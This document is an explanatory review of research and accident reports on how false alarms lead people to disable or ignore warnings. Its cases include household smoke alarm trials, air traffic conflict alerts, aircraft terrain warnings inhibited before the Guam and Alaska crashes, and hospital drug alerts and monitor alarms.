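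Mueller, Sidman and colleagues (2008), in *Randomized controlled trial of ionization and photoelectric smoke alarm functionality*, studied 761 low- to middle-income households in King County, Washington, that received either ionization or photoelectric alarms. Nine months later, 20% of the ionization alarms and 5% of the photoelectric alarms did not work. At 15 months, ionization alarms were 2.7 times as likely as photoelectric alarms to be missing or not working (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 4.1). The most common reason for both types was a disconnected or absent battery.

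Tormey's *Not all smoke alarms created equal* (2008), a press release from the research centre, adds that residents most often gave nuisance alarms as their reason for removing or disconnecting a battery. This supports the idea that false alarms were to blame, although some residents may have given that reason to avoid admitting that they had used the battery for something else.

The trial did not count fires or injuries, but the gap in the share of working alarms is large enough to matter more than modest differences in detection. If 80% of ionization alarms and 95% of photoelectric alarms are working, photoelectric alarms protect more homes as long as a working one gives adequate warning of more than 84% as many fires as a working ionization alarm does.

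In *Ionization and photoelectric smoke alarms in rural Alaskan homes*, Fazzini, Perkins and Grossman (2000) followed four Inupiat villages, two with ionization alarms and two with photoelectric ones. After six months, homes with ionization alarms had more than eight times the false alarm rate of homes with photoelectric alarms. Residents had disconnected 11 of the ionization alarms (19%) and two of the photoelectric ones (4%).

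This was a cohort study rather than a randomised trial. Every home in a village had the same type of alarm, so although 104 households answered the follow-up survey, the study in effect compared two pairs of villages. If a house in one village had recently burned down, its neighbours might have kept their alarms connected whatever the sensor, and the study could not have distinguished the effect of the fire from that of the alarm type. The villages were similar in income, household size and floor area, which makes some alternative explanations less likely.

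The longest of the trials took place in rural Iowa. Researchers replaced the battery-operated smoke alarms in more than 600 homes, choosing at random between ionization and photoelectric sensors and between carbon-zinc and lithium batteries. A volunteer firefighter on the research team returned after 12 and 42 months to test the alarms with chemical smoke. *Smoke Alarm and Battery Function 42 Months After Installation* (Peek-Asa, Yang and colleagues, 2010) reports the later results for all the alarms, and *Do nuisance alarms decrease functionality of smoke alarms near the kitchen?* (Yang, Jones and colleagues) reports on the alarm nearest each kitchen.

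| Iowa alarms | Nuisance alarm reported: ionization | Nuisance alarm reported: photoelectric | Working: ionization | Working: photoelectric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 12 months | 12.3% | 5.4% | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| All, 42 months | 11.4% | 5.9% | 78.2% | 85.5% |
| Nearest the kitchen, 12 months | 27.7% | 13.6% | 93.5% | 94.6% |
| Nearest the kitchen, 42 months | 25.6% | 13.3% | 80.0% | 86.4% |

After a year, the difference in how many alarms worked was small enough to be due to chance, although ionization alarms already made up 82% of those with a disconnected battery. By 42 months, the difference had grown to six or seven percentage points and was unlikely to be due to chance.

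That is still less than half the gap in King County after nine months. The Iowa residents knew when the tester was coming, so some may have put a battery back before the visit. The size of the homes may also have mattered. NIST found that most alarms were less likely to sound the farther they were from the cooking. *Smoke Alarms for Informal Settlements* describes a large rollout in Cape Town, where nuisance alarms were most frequent in small dwellings and in those with no partition between the cooking area and the bedroom. Many households there removed their alarms, but there was no comparison group, so it's hard to say how many would have done so anyway.

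The Iowa trial also shows how much neglect contributes to alarm failure, because batteries go flat whether or not an alarm gives false alarms. Near the kitchen, alarms with lithium batteries, which last up to ten times as long as zinc ones, were 7.9 percentage points more likely to work at 42 months than alarms with zinc batteries. Choosing a photoelectric sensor made a difference of 6.4 points.

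### How much of the gap nuisance alarms explain

Yang and colleagues used a mediation analysis to try to measure how much of the sensor's effect was due to nuisance alarms. The hypothesis is that an ionization sensor causes more nuisance alarms, which lead people to disable the alarm.

The researchers first estimated the effect of sensor type on whether an alarm worked, allowing for battery type, features of the household and whether the alarm had worked at 12 months. The odds of working (the chance that an alarm works divided by the chance that it doesn't) were 1.73 times as high for photoelectric alarms, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 2.74. When they also allowed for whether the household had reported a nuisance alarm in the past year, the ratio fell to 1.58, with an interval of 0.99 to 2.51. That interval includes 1, which would mean no difference between the sensors, so the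 effect of sensor type was no longer statistically significant.

Accounting for nuisance alarms lowered the estimate by only about a sixth on the logarithmic scale that these models use, which is too little to conclude that nuisance alarms explained the whole gap. The original result was only just statistically significant, so even this small change was enough to make it non-significant.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Kitchen alarms with a reported nuisance alarm had about half the odds of working, which corresponds to roughly 75% working instead of 86%. These reports were 12 percentage points more common for ionization alarms. Multiplying 0.12 by the 11-point difference gives 1.3 points, or about a fifth of the 6.4-point gap.

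The real share could well be larger. The researchers recorded only whether a household reported any nuisance alarm between months 30 and 42, so a single alarm from burnt toast counted the same as an alarm every evening. A resident who removed the battery in the first year would have had no nuisance alarms during those months, and could appear in the data as having a broken alarm but no nuisance alarms.

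The share could also be smaller, because the researchers assigned sensors at random but couldn't assign nuisance alarms. People who often burn their food may also tend to forget to buy batteries, in which case nuisance alarms and dead alarms would go together even if neither caused the other. The analysis allowed for smoking, older residents and safety habits, but households differ in many other ways. The trial is good evidence that the choice of sensor affects whether a kitchen alarm keeps working, but much weaker evidence about how much of that effect is due to false alarms.

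### The London trial

The largest of the three randomised trials got the opposite result. Rowland, DiGuiseppi and colleagues (2002), in *Prevalence of working smoke alarms in local authority inner city housing*, gave each of 2,145 households on two inner London estates one of five kinds of alarm. After 15 months, barely half of the households had a working alarm. The odds of working were 2.24 times as high for ionization alarms as for photoelectric alarms (confidence interval 1.75 to 2.87), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

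One possible explanation is a pause button, which two of the three ionization designs had and neither of the photoelectric designs did. A resident who can silence an alarm has less need to take out the battery. Ionization alarms with a lithium battery and a pause button performed best, with 66% still working, compared with 36% of photoelectric alarms with zinc batteries. The button may not explain all of the difference, and Peek-Asa and colleagues suggest that the trials may disagree because they differed in housing, batteries, nuisance alarms or length of follow-up.

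False alarms were a serious problem for the London residents, whichever type of sensor they had. For *Putting public health evidence into practice*, Roberts, Curtis and colleagues interviewed 58 adults from the trial and found that distress at false alarms was the main barrier to using an alarm. One mother who had forgotten how to turn hers off smashed it with a broom while her three-year-old screamed. An eight-year-old told the researchers, "When the smoke alarm goes off, I have to turn up the television." Three people took the battery out whenever they cooked.

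Some problems came from sounds other than false alarms. Thirteen people were unsure how to recognise the low-battery signal, and one woman's household, not knowing what the bleeping meant, took the battery out to stop it. Her alarm would count as disabled in the trials, although a false positive was not the cause.

A family that disables its smoke alarm bears much of the risk itself, whereas the driver who switches off an automatic brake shifts the danger onto strangers. Most of the residents interviewed thought their risk of fire was high. Roberts and colleagues argue that they made a rational decision about their immediate wellbeing, weighing a calm mealtime against a fire that might never come. Making operators bear the harm from misses may therefore not be enough to stop them from disabling a filter.

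### Compliance and reliance

The household trials mostly record whether the alarm still works, while laboratory experiments can show how an unreliable alarm affects people who keep it switched on.

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two ways of responding to a warning system: compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which is relaxing when it is silent, for example by attending to another task. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance and misses should reduce only reliance. If an alarm never misses a hazard, people can safely relax when it is silent, no matter how many false alarms it gives.

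Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students two tasks to do at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when its value left a safe range. These failures occurred in half of the 80 trials. One group had no help, and the other three had a computer voice alert that was either perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. The alert prone to false alarms caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The alert prone to misses gave no false alarms but caught only eight failures.

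After a true alarm, students with the perfect aid responded in 0.41 seconds on average and those with the miss-prone aid in 0.37. Students with the false-alarm aid took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds of students with no aid. They still accepted 93% of true alarms, so they were probably checking the gauge before believing the voice, rather than ignoring the alarms. The checking did not work very well, because they also accepted about a third of the false alarms. Overall, they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than the students without an aid.

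False alarms reduced reliance as well. Students in the false-alarm group could have ignored the gauge and concentrated on the joystick while the voice was silent, since their aid never missed a failure. But their tracking error averaged 243, compared with 182 in the miss-prone group and roughly 100 to 130 in the other two. The difference between 243 and 182 could be due to chance, but the false-alarm group clearly did worse than the group with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses and may lead people to conclude the whole system is unreliable.

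An experiment with 60 students casts some doubt on that explanation. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler asked them to look for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers. Before each grid, a red or green light indicated whether the digit was likely to be there. Afterwards the students learned whether they had been right, so both kinds of mistake were equally visible. In two of the groups, green was right 90% of the time, but red was right 95% of the time in one and 75% in the other. The students with the more accurate red light relaxed when they saw green, while those with the less accurate one made no measurable use of green. In two further groups, the researchers varied the accuracy of green instead, and this did not affect how students responded to red.

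The students in every group would have done better by simply following the lights. People can also trust warnings too much. In Meyer's earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students kept responding to warnings that carried no useful information, even after plenty of practice.

Conditions in these experiments were very different from those in a kitchen or a cockpit. Dixon and colleagues had about eight students in each group and gave them a failure every other trial, while most safety filters deal with rare hazards. The students also could not turn the aid off. The results are better evidence that false alarms change how people divide their attention than evidence of how large the effect would be at work.

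### Air traffic controllers

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for the same effect among working controllers. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may soon be too close together. The researchers examined radar tracks around 495 alerts and judged 45% of them false, with rates at individual centres ranging from 28% to 58%. If controllers learn from false alerts to ignore the system, those at centres with higher false alert rates should have missed more true alerts or taken longer to respond.

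Air traffic controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they missed more true alerts or responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. The researchers concluded that the alerting software did not need substantial changes.

This evidence deserves more weight than a laboratory task because the controllers were professionals handling real aircraft, but it does not prove that false alerts are harmless. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, a companion paper by Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), reports that the alerts came from only five facilities. Nobody assigned false-alert rates to those facilities at random. A busier centre might have had both more false alerts and more experienced staff, which could hide a modest effect of the false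 alerts.

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, found a similar pattern but reached a different conclusion. It examined 607 conflict alerts. Controllers at the centres that handle aircraft between airports did not respond to 62% of the alerts there, and none of these cases led to an operational error. Across all facilities, when controllers did respond, they had acted before the alert 67% of the time.

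The report estimates that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were nuisances, far more than the 45% that Wickens and colleagues called false. Its broader definition includes alerts that were correct by the software's own rules but gave the controller no useful information. The agency had asked for the research after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly, and the report urged the agency to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority.

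### Why controllers and households might differ

Precision alone can't explain why the controllers coped and the students did not, because it was nearly the same for both groups. In the false-alarm condition of Dixon and colleagues' experiment with students, 40 of 72 alarms (56%) were true. For the controllers, 55% of alarms were true.

A likelier explanation is that controllers have another good source of information, the radar display. Following the traffic on it is their main job, so they often know about a conflict before the alert appears and can quickly tell whether it matters. The students had to break off from another task to work out what an awkward gauge meant. Controllers may also have slowed down a little unnoticed, because a one-second delay, though large in the laboratory, would be hard to detect in radar tracks.

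Household smoke alarms also have much lower precision than controllers' alerts, because most families cook every day and go years without a fire. A smoke alarm's noise is painful, and people may need a ladder to stop it. Controllers have less freedom than households to ignore an alert, because the agency's procedures require them to evaluate the reason for it without delay.

The studies also measured different things. Wickens and colleagues measured whether people responded to the alerts they received, while the household trials measured whether the alarm could still sound. A controller who dismisses a false alert will still get the next one, but a resident who takes out a battery to finish cooking and forgets to put it back has no alarm until somebody notices. Both results could therefore be right, because people may respond well to an imperfect alarm while they have it and still disable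 it if they can.

Letting people silence one alert without losing the next may help. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended a snooze function for controllers that would bring back a suppressed alert if the situation met further criteria. The pause button on some of the London smoke alarms served a similar purpose, but the trial paired it only with ionization sensors, so the comparison between sensors can't show how much the button helped.

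## Terrain warnings inhibited before air crashes

Terrain warnings alert pilots or air traffic controllers when an aircraft gets too close to the ground. Unlike a smoke alarm with a pause button, which starts working again automatically, terrain warnings silenced because of false alerts have often stayed off until someone turned them back on.

Terrain warnings were inhibited at Guam before a Korean Air jet crashed there in 1997, and very probably on a commuter flight that hit a ridge in Alaska in 2016. The crew's mistakes were the main cause of both crashes, but investigators listed the inhibited warnings as a contributing factor each time. They call this kind of crash controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into ground they haven't noticed in time.

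### How a terrain warning works

A terrain warning system uses an aircraft's position and altitude to project its path, then compares that path with a stored map of the ground. The NTSB's *Collision with Terrain* (2018), the report on the Alaska crash, describes a Honeywell unit that gave a spoken caution when the aircraft was about 60 seconds from hazardous terrain. At about 30 seconds it gave a "pull up" warning, which it repeated until the aircraft was clear. The unit could only warn, whereas the automatic ground-avoidance system in some fighter jets also takes over the controls.

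The system also sounds an alert when ground clearance falls below a set minimum, even if the aircraft is not on a collision course. For this class of equipment, the minimum was 700 feet when the aircraft was well away from an airport. This margin leaves time to react if the ground rises or the aircraft sinks.

A fixed minimum height suits aircraft that cruise thousands of feet up and come near the ground only to land. An aircraft that normally cruises at 600 feet is below the minimum for most of the journey, so the alert sounds whether or not there is a mountain ahead. The pilot learns nothing from the alert, even when the map, sensors and computer are all working perfectly.

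Air traffic controllers have a ground-based equivalent, the minimum safe altitude warning. According to the NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain* (2000), the report on the Guam crash, the system's software compares each aircraft's transmitted altitude with a map of the terrain around the airport. Landing aircraft have to get close to the ground, so the software can check them against a line just below the normal descent path. If an aircraft is too low, or soon will be, an alert appears on the controller's screen and sounds in the control room, and someone then has to radio the pilot.

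### Guam, 1997

At about 1:42 a.m. on 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 from Seoul, a Boeing 747, hit Nimitz Hill about three nautical miles from Guam's airport. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board. The radio signal that guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps, staying above a minimum altitude until they passed each of several points. The captain, who was tired and expected to see the runway, went below two of these altitudes too early.

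In 1990, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) installed a minimum safe altitude warning at Guam that covered a radius of 55 nautical miles around the radar. In March 1993, the FAA developed a new version of the software that suppressed all alerts within 54 nautical miles, or about 96% (54²/55²) of the original area. This version went into operation in February 1995. Guam is only about 30 miles long, so the one-mile ring that still had a warning was entirely over the sea.

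The sources broadly agree on why the Guam warnings were inhibited. *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), a two-page document from the investigation, says the change was "neither a fluke nor a malfunction" and was meant to eliminate numerous nuisance alerts. The FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, a later account of the crash, attributes it to "reliability concerns". But when the NTSB asked for documents explaining the change, the FAA could not give specific reasons. None of these accounts gives the number of false alerts, so it's hard to judge whether a milder change would have been enough.

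FAA representatives described the inhibition as a temporary solution. The agency's inspectors noticed it in July 1995 but recorded it only as an "informational" item, which required no follow-up. They wrote that a new digital terrain map was on order and that its delivery had already been postponed from April to August. New software in April 1996 kept the inhibition, and the next inspection report, in April 1997, didn't mention it.

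### What 64 seconds might have done

After the crash, FAA technicians and NTSB investigators ran the flight through the system with its original settings. The system produced an alert 64 seconds before impact, as the aircraft descended through 1,700 feet. The table shows this alert alongside what the controller and crew were doing.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 72 to 56 | The radar controller is speaking to another air traffic centre |
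| 64 | The unrestricted system would have given a visible and audible alert |
| 21 | The radar controller answers another aircraft |
| 12 | An automatic callout in the cockpit announces the minimum height |
| 9 | A cockpit alert warns that the aircraft is sinking too fast; the first officer says the rate is okay |
| 6 | The first officer calls for the crew to abandon the landing; a separate long-range radar display begins a visual alert |
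| 4 | The captain begins to abandon the landing |

The NTSB calculated that the aircraft would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet if the captain had abandoned the landing 12 seconds before impact. An alert 64 seconds before impact would have left about 52 seconds to warn him and persuade him to act. The radar controller could no longer speak to the crew directly, because he had told them to switch to the airport tower's frequency. He would have had to call the tower, which had no working radar display, and the tower would have had to radio the aircraft. The NTSB concluded that there was enough time for this.

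That conclusion depends on the controller responding promptly. He was supposed to keep monitoring the flight after handing it over, but he didn't. He missed the visual alert on the long-range display, which continued for at least 23 seconds after the crash. An audible alarm would have been harder to miss, although he would have been on the line to the other centre for its first eight seconds.

The controller might also have been used to ignoring the alarm. Even after the FAA restored and retuned the system, controllers got about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, an unrestricted system would have produced some 16,000 of them in the two and a half years before the crash. The field study of controllers' conflict alerts found no sign that false alerts made controllers miss true ones, which is some reason for optimism, but those alerts were right more than half the time. Restoring the system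 would have given the people on flight 801 a better chance, though perhaps not as good as the 64 seconds suggest.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's failure to brief and carry out the approach properly and the first officer and flight engineer's failure to monitor him. It said that the captain's fatigue and Korean Air's inadequate training contributed to those failures. It also found that the FAA contributed to the accident by deliberately inhibiting the warning and managing the system poorly.

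Within 17 days of the crash, the FAA had adjusted the software to reduce false alerts and had the full system running again. This suggests that, at least by 1997, retuning was a practical alternative to switching off 96% of the coverage. The agency also ordered an inspection of 191 such systems nationwide, which found software errors at three airports, according to FlightGlobal.

Getting the alert to the tower controllers took much longer. In September 1999, an FAA representative told the NTSB that the tower at Guam was receiving audible alarms. Two weeks later, it emerged that the tower had the equipment but got no alarms, because the radar centre did not transfer responsibility for each aircraft's data to the tower. The FAA reconfigured the system on 24 October 1999, more than two years after the crash.

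### Near Togiak, 2016

On 2 October 2016, Hageland Aviation flight 3153, a Cessna 208B, left the Alaskan village of Quinhagak for Togiak. About 24 minutes later, it hit a ridge at about 2,300 feet, killing both pilots and the only passenger. The crew were flying under visual flight rules, so they had to see and avoid the terrain themselves, but they had probably entered cloud.

By day, flights like this could legally go as low as 500 feet above the ground, but the terrain alert required 700 feet. In *Hageland Aviation Cessna 208B Grand Caravan*, a presentation of the NTSB staff's findings, Frantz (2018) attributes the nuisance alerts to this difference. Flight 3153 spent most of its journey at an estimated 500 to 700 feet above the ground. When Honeywell simulated the flight, the system gave warnings to pull up almost continuously.

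The NTSB concluded that someone had probably inhibited the alerts for most or all of the flight. The evidence is circumstantial, because the crash destroyed the unit's memory. Investigators found the inhibit switch in the position that leaves the alerts on, but the impact could have moved it. With the alerts on, the two pilots would have heard "pull up" for most of the 24-minute flight, and it's hard to believe they would have put up with that when the switch was in front of them. Hageland's pilots routinely used the switch. The crew of a second company aircraft, which took off two minutes later and at first followed a similar route, had used it too, but they saw the cloud ahead and flew around it.

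With the alerts on, the system would have given a caution 46 seconds before the collision and a "pull up" warning 36 seconds before it. These times come from a simulation that assumed the aircraft flew level at 2,300 feet for the last three nautical miles. The simulation needed an assumed path because the aircraft's tracker reported its position only every six minutes, and the last report came about four minutes before the crash. The nearby peak was about 2,500 feet high, so a gentle climb of 350 feet per minute, begun at the "pull up" warning, would have just brought the aircraft level with the top. A steeper climb or a turn would have given more room, and the NTSB judged that there was enough time to escape.

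The system had no information about visibility, so it could not distinguish a pilot flying low in clear air from one flying low in cloud. In clear air, pilots could already see the ground the alert warned them about, so silencing it added little risk. Once the aircraft entered cloud, the same alert might have been the only thing that could prevent a crash. The NTSB noted that crews in this and similar accidents hit the ground only after visibility had worsened.

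### How pilots used the inhibit switch

Honeywell's guide said pilots should not engage the switch in normal operations. The switch was meant mainly for landing at airports missing from the system's database. Hageland had no written policy on the switch, but its managers told investigators that pilots could use it whenever they could see they were in no danger of hitting the ground.

One press of the switch stopped every spoken and visual alert until someone pressed it again, and Hageland gave no guidance on when to do that. One instructor, whom the company authorised to test other pilots, advised them to keep a hand by the switch until they had passed the terrain and then turn the alerts back on. She would remember to do so herself during the descent checklist, although the checklist didn't mention it. Another pilot would turn the alerts back on after landing if he had silenced them while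 approaching an airport that wasn't in the system's database. A pilot on the second aircraft could not recall when her crew had turned their alerts back on.

A white light on the instrument panel stayed lit while the alerts were off. Hageland's chief pilot called it "very, very difficult to ignore", but the NTSB suggested that pilots who used the switch often might stop looking at the light. The instructor thought she might once have found the alerts already off when she got into an aircraft. Honeywell recommended a test before every flight, which would have revealed that the alerts were off. Hageland tested the system only before the first flight of the day, and the crash happened on the third flight.

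The chief pilot told investigators that there was nothing "inherently unsafe" about flying at 500 feet. Pilots often couldn't fly higher without losing sight of the ground in low cloud, and hundreds of other operators used the same limit. More than two thirds of Hageland's destinations lacked the weather reports, communications or other facilities needed for flying on instruments. The chief pilot thought the certification standard for the warning didn't match the rules for flying, and that raising one company's minimum altitude would not fix that.

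According to Infotel, a Canadian news site, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt didn't think the pilots could have flown at that altitude with the alert sounding. "They had to inhibit it," he said.

The crew still didn't have to fly that low on this route. Less than an hour before the fatal flight took off, they had flown the opposite way between the same two villages at 4,500 feet. The route had facilities for instrument flying, and the employee who planned the flight with the captain had first suggested using them. The NTSB pointed out that although Hageland couldn't change the alert's threshold, it could decide how low its aircraft flew.

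As at Guam, the probable cause was the crew's conduct, here continuing into worsening visibility and failing to climb or turn away at once. The first contributing factors listed were Hageland's tolerance of routine inhibition and its lack of guidance on turning the alerts back on. The evidence that false positives led pilots to silence the warning is stronger than at Guam, because pilots and managers described the practice under questioning. The NTSB lists four other crashes in Alaska between 2010 and 2015 in which aircraft hit terrain with the alerts inhibited, including another Hageland flight.

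### A demonstration flight at Mount Salak

On 9 May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet 100 on a demonstration flight for potential customers hit Mount Salak in Indonesia, killing all 45 people on board. Indonesian investigators reported that the terrain warning first sounded 38 seconds before impact. The captain switched it off, apparently because he thought the terrain database was wrong. The investigators' simulations indicated that the crew could have avoided the mountain if they had reacted within 24 seconds of the first warning.

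The Superjet crash is weaker evidence that false positives lead people to weaken a filter. At Guam and in Alaska, people silenced the warning after many needless alerts, whereas the Superjet's captain mistook a true warning for a false one. An operator can make that mistake without having had many needless alerts, if an error in the terrain database seems more likely than high ground nearby.

### Who gave up the protection

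The three operators differed in what they stood to lose. At Guam, false alerts burdened controllers, and the FAA's regional office approved inhibiting the warnings, but passengers and crews lost the protection, probably without knowing it. According to an FAA inspection report, the agency notified pilots of the inhibition, but neither investigators nor the FAA could find the notice, and the FAA said it wouldn't normally issue one.

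Like the families who disconnected their smoke alarms, the pilots in Alaska and Indonesia silenced a warning that protected their own lives. The risk didn't deter them, probably because they believed that they could see the danger for themselves or that there was none.

The warnings were also off for different lengths of time. The Superjet's captain wrongly silenced them less than a minute before the crash. Hageland's pilots could leave the alerts off for a whole flight or longer, and the FAA left Guam's off for two and a half years. A long inhibition may start for a good reason and continue after that reason no longer applies, because no alarm sounds to make anyone reconsider.

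### Maps, thresholds and switches that reset

A better terrain map helps when the warning system's existing map is wrong. The FAA's order for a new map suggests that this was part of the problem at Guam. The crew at Mount Salak might have hesitated to switch off the warning if they had had good reason to trust the database. A newer map would have made no difference in Alaska, because although the Cessna's database was four years old, its terrain data for the crash site was the same as in the latest version.

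Hageland's pilots needed a terrain alert suited to low flying. In 2017, before the crash investigation ended, the NTSB asked the FAA to find ways to protect aircraft that often fly below the alert's threshold while reducing nuisance alerts. A revised standard took effect that August and set the en route threshold at 500 feet for new models of the equipment, but not for units already in service. On flight 3153's estimated path, a system with a 500-foot threshold would have given no alerts for most of the cruise.

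A lower minimum gives pilots less warning of rising ground, but they are more likely to leave the alert on. Some false alerts would remain, because an aircraft flying at exactly 500 feet over uneven ground will keep dipping below the threshold.

The NTSB also recommended that the FAA change its equipment standard so that alerts do not stay inhibited indefinitely if the pilot forgets to turn them back on. It cited research showing that pilots often forget tasks they planned to do later, especially when they are busy or interrupted. Hageland had already added a step to its approach and landing checklist to turn the alerts back on, and the NTSB asked the FAA to work with other operators on similar procedures. But pilots still have to remember to use a checklist, and a step at the end of the flight wouldn't help a crew that encounters high terrain earlier.

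The recommendation doesn't specify how a switch should reset. A timer that restored the alerts after five minutes could become a nuisance itself, because a pilot cruising at 600 feet would have to press the switch about five times between Quinhagak and Togiak, and might soon do so without thinking. The system could instead turn the alerts back on once the aircraft had climbed above the minimum clearance. Pilots could then fly low without the alerts, and would get them back if they climbed towards higher ground, as flight 3153 did in its last four minutes. This wouldn't protect a crew that flew into cloud without climbing first, so a time limit might still be useful as a backup.

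## Drug alerts and patient monitors in hospitals

Doctors who tire of drug alerts usually dismiss them one at a time, with a click, whereas pilots could silence every terrain alert with one switch. Nurses can turn down the alarms on bedside monitors or switch them off. Unlike pilots, doctors and nurses who ignore a true warning endanger the patient rather than themselves.

Clinicians override about 80% of drug interaction alerts. Many of those overrides are correct, so the figure doesn't prove that clinicians have stopped paying attention. But clinicians also dismiss correct alerts, and in 2013 a boy nearly died after a doctor and a pharmacist did so. Making alerts harder to dismiss can hurt patients too. One randomised trial tested an alert that made a risky drug combination almost impossible to prescribe. The trial ended early because the alert delayed treatment that four patients needed.

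### Why the alerts are so imprecise

Prescribing software checks each order against stored rules about doses, allergies and drug interactions. If an order breaks a rule, the software shows an alert, and the clinician can change the order or override the alert. The rules describe drugs in general, but the danger depends on the patient. Two drugs that interact badly may still be the right treatment for someone who needs both and whose doctors are watching for side effects.

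Some false alerts occur because the software doesn't use information in the patient's record. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* deals with allergy alerts about drugs that patients have already taken without trouble. Others occur because the record is incomplete. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot trial of alerts about anticoagulants (drugs that prevent blood clots), found that 16 of 243 alerts were false for this reason. That is a low rate, and the team had designed the alerts carefully with their intended users.

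Bedside monitors track blood pressure, breathing, oxygen level and the heart's electrical activity. They sound an alarm when a reading crosses a limit or when the software detects an abnormal heart rhythm. Movement can produce electrical noise that looks like a deadly rhythm. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) includes a recording in which six of the seven leads (electrical views of the heart) seemed to show a dangerously fast rhythm. The seventh showed a normal heartbeat, and the patient's blood pressure hadn't changed. The researchers thought the patient was probably doing something like brushing their teeth.

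The bedside screen normally displayed two leads, and the one clean lead was not among them, so a nurse reading the screen could easily have made the same mistake as the software. Using all the leads, or checking the heart rhythm against blood pressure, would help the monitor distinguish real alarms from false ones. Manufacturers add to the problem by deliberately choosing settings that produce many false positives, according to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*.

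### A month of alarms in intensive care

Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound. Each occupied bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes.

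Four nurse researchers then judged 12,671 alarms for six abnormal rhythms, using the heart recordings, other sensors and medical records.

| Alarm | What it reports | Alarms | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole | No heartbeat | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | Chaotic rhythm | 158 | 32% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | Run of fast beats from the lower chambers | 3,861 | 87% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | Similar run at 50 to 100 beats a minute | 4,361 | 95% |
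| Pause | Three seconds without a beat | 2,239 | 88% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | Slow beats from the lower chambers | 1,260 | 97% |

Overall, 89% of these alarms were false. One patient, whose heart signal was weak in most leads, accounted for 5,725 of the alarms. Even if all of those were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were also false, so that patient doesn't explain the high rate.

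Even an accurate alarm could be useless. The researchers confirmed 502 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, but 334 came from one patient whose implanted device quickly corrected the rhythm. Of the other 168, only 12 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend drug treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. A nurse who ignored every ventricular tachycardia alarm that month would have been right more than 99% of the time but would have missed emergencies in six patients.

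The researchers counted the alarms and judged their accuracy, but did not test whether nurses who heard more of them responded more slowly. Their results show that staff had plenty of reason to start ignoring the alarms, but not that they did.

### When overriding an alert is correct

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts and estimated that clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55% to 96%. The override rate can be even higher across all types of medication alert. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that clinicians using one record system overrode 98% of the 850,672 medication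 alerts they saw in 2023.

Suppose only one alert in ten matters. A perfect clinician would accept that one and override the other nine. A clinician who accepted one alert in ten at random would have the same 90% override rate, but would miss 90% of the hazards on average. To tell the two apart, someone has to check whether each override was right for the patient.

Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts, from about two million medication orders, according to HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts*. The researchers classified about half of the overrides as appropriate. If that proportion held throughout, roughly 40,000 overrides would be questionable. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides varied from 3.2% to more than 90% between studies, so an average would be a poor guide to any particular hospital.

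Even inappropriate overrides don't prove alert fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Only three of the 22 reported how many overrides were inappropriate.

Ray and colleagues argue that if clinicians were simply worn out, they would override different types of alert at similar rates. But Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 85% of alerts suggesting a substitute from the approved drug list, compared with 53% of all alerts, so they were apparently still distinguishing between types. In another study that Ray and colleagues discuss, inappropriate overrides were most common for drug-interaction alerts, although clinicians overrode other types more often. They may have underestimated the danger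 of drug interactions, in which case explaining its severity more clearly would help more than showing fewer alerts.

Alert fatigue should worsen with exposure, and some evidence suggests that it does. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who saw more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who saw fewer than 10. The study relied partly on self-reports and compared nurses at a single point in time, so busier or more difficult wards might explain the difference.

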